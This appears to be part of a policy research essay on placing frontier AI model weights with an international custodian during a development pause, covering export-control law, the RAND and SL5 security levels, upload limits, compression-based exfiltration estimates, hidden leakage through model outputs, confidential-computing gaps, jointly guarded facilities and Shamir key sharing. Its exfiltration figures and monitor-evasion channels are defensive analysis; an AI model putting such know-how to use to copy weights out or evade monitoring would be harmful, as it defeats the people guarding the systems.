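Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought the department did not yet have it. S&P Global (2026) reported that the under secretary in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

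The government lifted the controls on both models within three weeks, by July 1. A second letter on June 26 had already removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to the text quoted by Tech Policy Press. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the suit once access returned. No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

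Judging by this episode, the government could very quickly enforce the "nobody runs it" part of a pause, at least for models that a company serves from its own computers. But it could use the same power to block a deposit. Sending weights to a custodian abroad would be an export in a much more ordinary sense than letting a customer type questions, and a custodian in the United States would presumably employ many foreigners. Although the special classification for weights is gone, Commerce could write another letter. The second letter to Anthropic is a rough model for the permission a custodian would need, since it named the permitted holders and covered their foreign staff. Commerce could withdraw such a permission as easily as it gave it, so a treaty should require Congress to put the exemption in a statute.

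Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare this risk to satellite navigation, where America's ability to deny its GPS signal led even friendly countries to pay for their own systems. Governments with that experience might find shared custody more attractive if it gave them a right of access that Washington could not revoke alone.

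### Does the American framework allow sharing with foreign governments?

Nobody has published an account of what legal authority a custodian would need. Executive Order 14409 describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't mention foreign governments and disclaims any mandatory licensing. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed the detailed framework in August 2026 and kept it secret.

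During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it, according to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These are small-scale custody conditions, and American companies are apparently willing to accept them for a month. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

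Britain's AI Security Institute examines advanced models before release and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the institute unreleased models, arguing that American companies' systems should first be checked for safety in the United States. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). About two weeks later the administration reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

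So Britain may receive early access, though the permission rests on no public rule. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published the day after that news, still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved. The companies followed the September request even though it had no announced legal basis. A custodian might get its first deposits through a similar request from the White House, but a later president could end the arrangement with another request. If the US government hesitated to let its closest intelligence partner test a model, it would need a lot of persuading to let an international body keep the weights.

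### China and the European Union

Chinese law gives the government ample power over companies. The Civil Code allows the state to expropriate property in the public interest for fair compensation, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology with military uses and related data, and a separate catalogue restricts exports of certain AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation. None of these laws mentions model weights, but officials could probably apply them to a deposit abroad. A Chinese developer would need permission to deposit its weights, and would have little chance of refusing a government order to do so. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, which leaves less for a custodian to hold.

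The European Union can examine AI models and remove them from the market more easily than it can take possession of their weights. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and may require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a recall leaves the weights with the company. The EU's export rules cover electronic transfers of listed software and technology, but the list does not include weights as such. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, like the American constitution, requires fair compensation for expropriation. The Union is responsible for trade policy and its member states for national security, so both would have to join a treaty on weights. Euratom is a precedent for common ownership of a dangerous material, but European governments agreed to it when their nuclear industries were young and mostly public.

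| | Stopping weights from leaving | Testing or withdrawing a model | Forcing a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, by individual letter, untested in court | A voluntary framework, with export orders as a threat | New statute and compensation |
| China | Export and technology licences, which do not name weights | Security reviews of public AI services | Existing powers probably suffice |
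| European Union | Dual-use export rules, which do not list weights | AI Act | New EU or national law, and compensation |

These differences would affect when each country deposits its weights. Beijing could order its companies to deliver within weeks. An American developer could ask a judge to block the handover, and might keep its weights for a year or more during the litigation. China would be unlikely to deposit first on those terms. The treaty could avoid this problem by requiring all parties to deposit on the same day, after every party has passed the laws it needs. American legislation should also allow companies to sue only for money, so that a dispute over compensation could not delay the deposit.

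## Could the weights be guarded against the strongest states?

No existing facility could run a leading model for the public and also protect its weights from a determined attack by the most capable states. A running model needs chips that hold the decrypted weights, software that handles them, and a large flow of data out of the building, and a thief can exploit each of these. Guarding a copy that nobody runs is much easier, and governments already have most of the methods.

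### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for this problem ranks a system by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, basic access controls |
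| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logged access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, handling equivalent to top secret, eight independent layers |

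The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A vault containing the world's strongest models would probably be a top-priority target, so a custodian would need SL5. SL5 means only that a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

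The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. No public test can settle this. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND also warns that strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. A custodian with perfect defences would protect little if the depositor had left a backup on an ordinary company server.

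RAND mostly assumes in its analysis that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It expects weights to be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use force at home. Its list of 38 kinds of attack includes armed break-in and military takeover. A company in California can mostly leave those to the police and the army, but an international custodian cannot, because its host state might be the attacker. One possible answer is to use guards from rival states.

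### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into a specification that companies can build to. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The budget therefore understates the threat, because the state has already paid for these and only has to cover the cost of using them again.

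The draft first requires that the protected network have no connection to any outside network. The protected network may cover several sites, but every link between them must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers may handle the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one building and may not have a network connection to another enclave. If staff need to move more data than the enclave's outgoing limit allows, they must carry it on encrypted drives.

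An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers cannot log in and experiment there, as many of them normally would. They can experiment in the wider protected network, where programs can send requests to the model but cannot access its weights.

The rooms follow American rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could analyse from outside. The racks that hold the weights need a second layer of shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of

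10<sup>100/10</sup> = 10 billion

in power. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time.

Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. The employer investigates everyone and, at the top two levels, also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

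The last group of measures covers what enters the building. The operator keeps an inventory of suppliers, tests a sample of AI chips before accepting them and inspects critical parts with methods such as X-rays. An attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other defence. The operator also quarantines and screens incoming data, because text or code can carry hidden content meant to manipulate a model that reads it.

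### The target date and the open problems

The task force wants leading AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft covers only the measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips, and leaves the rest for later versions. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 would take at least five years with active support from national security agencies, which would mean 2031 or later.

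Thiergart and colleagues list many unsolved problems. They do not know whether chips with the necessary protections will be available in time, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top state. Nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content in incoming data. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the drafters question how much assurance that gives. The draft also leaves the limit on outgoing data blank, for each operator to set according to the size of its models.

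Some of these problems would be less serious for a custodian than for a company. Weights stored at one site need no long-distance link, and a model that nobody runs receives no incoming data. Member states could also inspect the building themselves instead of relying on a certificate from its operator.

Vetting staff would be harder. The drafters doubt that private companies can investigate staff well enough without government help, and they have not settled how to run equivalent checks on non-US citizens. A multinational custodian would employ people from many countries but have no police or intelligence records, so it would have to ask each government about its own nationals. A government planning a theft could then vouch for its agent. The two-person rule would help if the two people always came from rival countries.

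### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than a stolen email or piece of source code, which can disappear into ordinary traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this size might make weights much easier to secure, because the defender can limit how much data leaves the building in a given time. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by that route, whatever the method of attack. The limit still works if the thief controls every computer inside, provided that separate hardware enforces it.

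The shortest possible time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the limit. For a two-terabyte model behind a link capped at 10 kilobytes a second, that is

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>4</sup> bytes per second = 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or a little over six years. A popular service might send its users 200 megabytes a second. It would send as much data as the whole model contains in

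2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 10<sup>4</sup> seconds,

which is under three hours.

The figure for the popular service is realistic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the same line of research, says the main difficulty is that a company cannot set the limit below the amount of data its customers need. A comment on the post estimates that Google's models produced about 200 terabytes of output in July 2025, or roughly 77 megabytes a second. This estimate relies on a guess that a tenth of the text Google processed was output, but even a much lower figure would let a thief move a model out within days. An operator could spread the service over ten data centres and give each a tenth of the limit. This would raise the minimum time needed to move a model out from three hours to 28, but the operator would then have ten copies to guard.

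A thief can also compress the weights before sending them out. Brown and Mazeika found in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that attackers could compress weights up to 16-fold with little loss of quality if they didn't need the compressed file to run efficiently. Two terabytes would become 125 gigabytes, which would take about 145 days to send at 10 kilobytes a second, instead of six years. To make it take six years again, the operator would have to lower the limit to 625 bytes a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. It also considers making weights harder to compress and adding hidden marks that would help trace a stolen copy.

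RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate users. Who is right probably depends on how many users there are. At two bytes per token (a word or part of one), a limit of 10 kilobytes a second would allow 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 English words, each second. That could supply more than 900 people reading continuously at four words a second. A custodian could therefore serve a few hundred inspectors and safety researchers under a strict limit, but not the public.

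Better compression of the text could raise that number. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* outlines a design in which a weaker model outside the protected area sends short questions to the strongest model and uses the answers to write the reply. Ten yes-or-no answers take up ten bits, so a link of 10 kilobytes a second could carry 8,000 sets of ten answers every second. Users would get only some of the stronger model's ability.

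*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking users' identities and requiring every outgoing message to answer an incoming request. Gekker and colleagues suggest going further and proving mathematically that network equipment cannot send more than its limit. Such a proof would be especially useful to a custodian, because rival states could each check it without trusting the engineers who built the equipment.

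None of this stops someone from walking out with a drive, so the draft standard also needs its doors and two-person rules. Limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent distillation either.

### What confidential computing does not protect against

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect data, such as model weights, while a chip is using it. The weights stay encrypted outside a protected area of the processor, which decrypts them for use, and neither the host computer's operating system nor its administrators can look inside that area. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which code is running, called an attestation, and the owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until they have verified the attestation.

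RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for everyday use. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is now working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to add it to their commercial services.

The protection has gaps that matter more to a custodian than to a business renting computers. According to Thiergart and colleagues, makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks also depend on a protected area in the host computer's main processor, so the AI chip cannot defend itself if that processor fails. Current designs also cannot stop an attacker from extracting data through a sequence of individually permitted operations.

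These features may be enough for a bank that rents a server and mainly worries about a curious administrator or a hacker in another account. A custodian has to worry about a host state that controls the building, employs expert engineers and could keep the machines for months after a seizure, and the makers do not promise protection against such an attacker.

### The secure weight module

In 2024 RAND recommended developing a device for AI modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that banks use for their cryptographic keys. The unit uses a key on request but never outputs it. Gekker and colleagues describe an equivalent for AI, the secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case. The module would take in questions and return answers, but its hardware would have no command for copying the weights.

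Today's protected servers depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its designers would write the weights once into a separate part of the memory, with fixed connections that let the chip use them but not send them out. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if sensors detected someone trying to open the case. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove it secure, which is impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

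Nobody has built such a module. Banks' security modules do fairly simple calculations, but this one would need the power of a full AI processor. Kimi K3, the open-weight model described earlier, needs eight processors, so a module for a model of that size would have to enclose all eight or encrypt everything that passes between them. Gekker and colleagues aim to keep the loss of speed below 10%. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years.

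A custodian planning to open in 2027 could not rely on the module, but the treaty could require it later. The custodian might begin by only storing the weights, then move to hosting their use once the hardware exists.

### Where the laboratories stand

AI companies do not publish their security levels, so any rating of them is an estimate. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the head of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice at leading companies below SL5. It forecasts that, on the current path, AI will be able to automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

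AI companies' written security commitments were weak in 2025. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level does not cover theft by criminal syndicates or a company's own employees. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

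This year Gekker and colleagues estimated that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. Several of the group work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work for bias. The estimate implies that leading companies were generally still short of SL3 at the time. A company can have individual measures well above its overall level, however. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing data, and RAND does not list hardware limits of that kind until SL4. A fair guess for late 2026 is that leading companies are around SL2 or SL3, with some SL4 measures in place.

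If that is right, a custodian would receive models that had spent months or years under protection that a capable state could defeat, and a state might already have copies. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to tighten security when talks begin, since every intelligence service would learn from the talks which files were about to become harder to reach.

### Why a dormant deposit is easier to guard

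The draft standard has to let a company train models, study them and use them for research every day. A custodian that only stores weights can avoid most of what makes the standard difficult.

| What a thief could exploit | Dormant deposit | Model in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing data | None | Up to hundreds of megabytes a second |
| Decrypted weights | Only during a test | Constantly, in many chips |
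| Software that handles the weights | None between tests | A large and changing collection |
| Incoming data | None after delivery | Every user's requests |
| People who need access | Guards and a few key holders | Engineers, operators and researchers |
| Places to guard | One vault, perhaps with a backup | Many data centres |

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether it could still operate if it did. A custodian of dormant files could easily keep access that limited. It would also have less to protect than a company, because it would not hold the methods used to train the models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that knowledge of such methods cannot be locked away as a single file, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation.

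Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Before anyone builds them, Nevo wants small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, partly as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. A custodian would not need to train models during a pause, so it could begin with a vault and one pilot site, at a small fraction of the full cost.

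The deposit would be most exposed when the custodian had to handle it. The custodian would have to bring the file in and check its hash on delivery, and may later need to run the model to find out whether open-weight models have caught up. It could run these tests on isolated machines and release only whether each answer was right or wrong. For 10,000 questions, those results would take up 1,250 bytes, far too few to carry a useful part of the weights.

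Shielded rooms and vetted staff would not stop an army. Soldiers who seized a dormant deposit would have only an encrypted file, provided the keys were in other countries. If they seized a running service, however, they would have machines with the decrypted weights in memory, and engineers who could try to extract the weights.

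## Could rival states guard one facility together?

Rival states could probably guard a vault of encrypted weights together, using methods that American and Soviet inspectors developed for missiles. A facility that runs the models would be much harder to share, because at least one side would distrust the chips. Researchers have proposed several designs for shared computing sites, but nobody has built even a small one. These designs are mainly for checking claims about a model, which takes far less time than custody.

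Standards such as SL5 assume that the operator can vet its staff and then rely on them. In a joint facility, any American guard might work for American intelligence and any Chinese technician for Chinese intelligence. Scher and Thiergart point out that rival states, unlike most organisations, also have to worry about flaws deliberately hidden in their chips.

Each state would fear that the other might steal its weights or tamper with the equipment so that a test gave a false result or an alarm failed. Precautions against tampering can make theft easier, because a state that examines a machine closely also gets a chance to copy what is on it or plant something. To address this problem for new hardware, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared laboratory where both sides test each device together. If one state tested a device in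 its own laboratory, the other could not be sure it came back unchanged. Taking turns would not help, because whoever tested last could alter it.

Sensors raise a similar difficulty. A power meter can help show that a chip is not running a secret job, but a meter that takes 1,000 readings a second can leak the data the chip is processing. Harack and colleagues propose using averaged readings, which reveal much less.

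### How a trusted cluster divides the work

Suppose a country claims that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and a rival wants to check. The country will not hand over the weights, but the rival does not trust results from the country's own machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trusted cluster for such cases, where each side controls the part of the site that addresses its own concerns.

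| Measure | Who carries it out | Fear it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the chips and other equipment | Inspecting side | Rigged machines could give a false result |
| Guard and operate the equipment | Inspecting side | Someone could alter it after installation |
| Control the outer room, and block wires and radio signals | Inspected side | The machines could transmit the weights |
| Watch the operators and their screens | Inspected side | Operators could call up secrets unrelated to the test |
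| Check people as they leave | Inspected side | Someone could carry out a drive |
| Limit and read the outgoing data | Inspected side | The test results could contain hidden pieces of the model |

The inspected side can check the outgoing data more effectively if it knows which tests the inspectors will run, because it can then predict part of the results and look closely at anything unexpected. It still has to trust its own guards at the exit, whom the inspectors might bribe, but it already runs that risk in its own data centres.

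The design is weakest when the inspectors need the same kind of chip as the model's owner, for example to reproduce a calculation exactly. A chip from the owner's suppliers could have a hidden flaw that falsifies the test. The inspectors could ask the owner to convert its code to run on their chips, then compare the results. They could also imitate the owner's chip in software, but one expert interviewed for the study estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times, which rules out all but the smallest tests.

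### Chips that neither side can fully check

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a "mutually trusted data center" would take one to six years to develop. The range is wide partly because they do not know whether existing AI chips would be good enough. Both sides would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC or the memory maker Micron, had introduced a weakness. Chips with openly published designs are far slower than leading AI chips, and developing a fast chip that both sides trusted might take years of joint work. States could start sooner if they strictly limited outgoing data and required staff to live on site with little outside contact, though this would take more political will.

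Accidental security flaws are common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing and related security features. Deliberate flaws can be harder to find, because a manufacturer could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the chip's layout. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defences and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

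According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the protections in current AI chips suit tasks on a single chip better than tasks spread over many. This is a further problem because frontier models generally need several chips to run.

A vault that only stores weights needs no AI chips, so each state could bring its own simple computer to compute the hash of the encrypted file. If the hashes differed, the states would know something was wrong before accepting the deposit.

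### Monitoring the connections instead

Some work from 2026 tries to avoid the need for any processor that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It has four main steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could hold a secret message. Where it needs random numbers, each side contributes half of the randomness, so neither can choose the result.
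2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure testing facility.

Passive glass splitters divide the light in the cables and give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The splitters contain no computer that anyone could reprogram. Random checks are also cheap. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would catch at least one false record with a probability of

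1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 96%.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. Because of rounding differences between runs, inspectors who repeat a calculation have to tolerate small mismatches, and a thief could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues consider a service with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

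At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than three days. On the same assumptions, a test cluster of eight chips would leak 1,600 bits a second, so stealing the model would take about 160 years. Running the model so that every calculation is exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already do so. The gateway still suits a small joint facility much better than a public service.

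So far the team has only simulated the gateway. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The team expects real hardware to keep up, because network companies already use similar components at full speed. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the physical security a verification system would need. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters. Inspectors would randomly examine simple parts, such as the splitters. Each side would distrust any processor made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. Inspectors would work in teams of people from diverse backgrounds and would also watch each other.

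### What states and companies have tried

The closest test with AI involved organisations that wanted to cooperate. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which all sides could inspect the code before it ran on their private data. The demonstration shows that the software can work, but it does not show whether the hardware would withstand a government with physical access to the machines.

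Microsoft and Huawei have also let foreign governments examine their source code in controlled rooms, as Harack and colleagues mention. But they warn that nobody can wipe an inspector's memory like a computer's. For sensitive cases, they suggest that an inspector answer each question only with "compliant" or "not compliant", perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside the building.

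Arms control offers the best evidence about guards. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Rival states can evidently inspect each other's sites for years. But these inspectors only had to check large containers, whereas guards at a weights facility would have to search each person for a storage device smaller than a coin.

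### What changes when the weights stay for years

Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data centre" that a third country or an international body would control and both rivals would inspect. Nothing would enter or leave unless both rivals agreed. They think that construction could start immediately but that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They mainly want the site for verification, though they also discuss larger centres that would train or run models. Permanent custody of weights would place greater demands on the design.

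In a trusted cluster, the model's owner checks people at the exit because a theft would hurt the owner. Under custody, the owner is also a suspect, since it may want its model back for a breakout and its guards might let its own thief through. Every depositor would need guards at the same door. The division of the chips fails in a similar way, because each depositor both inspects and is inspected. One solution is to give each model its own room and machines, so that its owner's rivals could supply the chips without touching anyone else's deposit.

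A site that runs models also has to keep replacing parts. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta that imply about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. For a facility with 1,000 chips over five years, that comes to

1,000 × 24 × 365 × 5 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 880 failures.

Each repair could bring in an altered part, so both sides would have to inspect the replacement and watch the technician. A trusted cluster that runs for a week at a time needs far fewer repairs, and its users can wipe it after each test.

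Staffing also grows quickly. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. If three states each wanted a guard at every post, a vault with four posts would need about 60 guards and a running facility with 20 posts would need about 300, not counting engineers. The two-person rule would also be too weak, since guards from two allied states could cooperate against the third.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code could live on site, with little contact with home, until their knowledge is outdated. That might take months or a couple of years when AI is advancing quickly. A successful pause would slow AI progress and keep their knowledge current for longer, so the isolation would have to last longer too. Harack and colleagues doubt that people would accept years of isolation in most circumstances. The custodian should therefore keep almost all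 its staff away from readable weights.

More time also helps attackers. Cankaya notes that they can build replicas of the security system and practise in secret. But a spy who has to stay hidden can fail by being caught once, so several imperfect checks may be enough to deter a secret theft. They would not deter a government that had already decided to leave the treaty.

False alarms would accumulate too. A hash may fail to match because of a theft, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every mismatch as theft, but they could miss a real theft if they dismissed them all. They would need to measure the normal error rate before the first deposit and agree on how to investigate anything above it.

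A single failure would also do more damage at a joint custodian than at a trusted cluster. A thief might get several countries' best models at once, while a leak from a trusted cluster exposes a copy of one model and leaves its owner with the original. Harack and colleagues would let either party wipe or destroy the site's memory if that party feared an attack. This does little harm during a test, but at a site with the only lawful copies, it would let any party destroy its rivals' models. A custodian should limit that right to machines that are running a model, and keep encrypted backups in another building.

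### Where should the facility stand?

Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral country for verification, and Scher and Thiergart mention one as a possibility. The host, rather than either rival, would then control the roads, the power supply and the customs office, and could delay a shipment of parts or refuse entry to an inspector. Harack and colleagues expect a site used only for verification to give its host little power, which would not be true of a site holding the world's strongest models. They suggest building several sites in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut its site down.

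A custodian could save time by using an existing building, but Harack and colleagues warn that inspecting every inch of it might use up that time. The United States had a similar problem with its new embassy in Moscow. It stopped construction in 1985 after finding that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure, and the building did not open until 2000.

Two mirrored sites, such as one in the United States and one in China, would avoid the need to find a neutral host. Each would have the same design, equal numbers of guards from both countries and an encrypted copy of every deposit. A government that expelled the foreign guards could expect to lose its own guards at the other site. If a fire destroyed one site, the other would still have every deposit. But each rival would have a full set of encrypted files on its territory, and other countries would have to trust the two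 strongest AI powers not to make a deal with each other.

The quickest option is to leave the weights in national sites and station foreign inspectors there. Scher and colleagues' draft would already send inspectors into many data centres. Under its timetable, authorities would find and start monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the tenth day, and international inspectors would accompany all major chip transfers. The custodian could use some of these inspectors. But the arrangement would last only as long as the treaty. When the arms treaty behind the missile inspections expired in December 2009, the American inspectors left the Russian factory they had been monitoring.

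States could begin with national sites and move the encrypted weights to neutral vaults in stages, with each rival sending a comparable model at the same time. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar gradual approach for computing power. A small test cluster beside each vault would be enough for inspections, and the states could put off building a larger joint facility until someone has shown that a small one works. None of these sites should be on a military base, because the host's armed forces would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

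## Who could unlock the weights, and could the models still be used?

A custodian can encrypt the weights and divide the key among states, so that nobody can read the weights until several states agree. The mathematics for this has been public since 1979. The states lose much of that control when a machine decrypts the weights to run the model, because whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. A divided key therefore works much better for a model that is kept in storage, or used by a few hundred testers in a guarded building, than for one offered to the public.

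### Dividing the key instead of the file

The custodian would encrypt the weights with a random key and divide the key among the holders. The key is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, while the weights file is one or two terabytes. The encrypted file could be stored in several vaults.

Forethought describes giving each founding country a part of the encrypted weights. Dividing only the key would satisfy the same rule, with shares small enough to fit on a card. Dividing the weights would be clumsier because, in the standard method, each share is about as large as the data being divided. Nine shares of a two-terabyte model would take up 18 terabytes, and the holders would have to bring most of them together for every test.

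The standard method is the cryptographer Adi Shamir's threshold scheme, which turns a secret number into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about doing this with ordinary locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. For nine states, any six of which can open the vault, the same reasoning gives 126 locks and 56 keys per state.

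Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to recover the secret number 5. Two points determine a straight line, so the custodian picks a line that starts at 5 and has a random slope, here 3:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each state receives one point on the line:

f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11, f(3) = 14.

If the states with 8 and 14 cooperate, they can calculate the slope, (14 − 8) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3, and subtract it from 8 to get 5. The states with 11 and 14 also find a slope of 3, and 11 − 2 × 3 = 5. The states with 8 and 11 get the same answer.

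A state that has only the share 8 learns nothing about the secret. The secret might be 5 with a slope of 3, or 12 with a slope of 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all remain equally likely. Without remainders, if slopes were positive, a share of 8 would rule out every secret above 8.

A real scheme does the same with a prime number larger than any possible key. For a threshold of six, it replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients, because six points are needed to determine it.

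### Six to unlock, four to block

Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, and five would learn nothing. The number that could block is

9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

Other thresholds would give a different balance:

| Shares needed, out of nine | States that can block | Shares the group can afford to lose | Shares a thief can hold and still learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
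| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Shamir recommends a threshold just over half for protecting a key, because it protects equally well against lost and stolen shares. Forethought's higher threshold seems better for a pause, when unlocking the weights too easily is a greater danger than losing access to them. Requiring every share would be safer still against theft, but if one government lost its share, the model would be unreadable forever.

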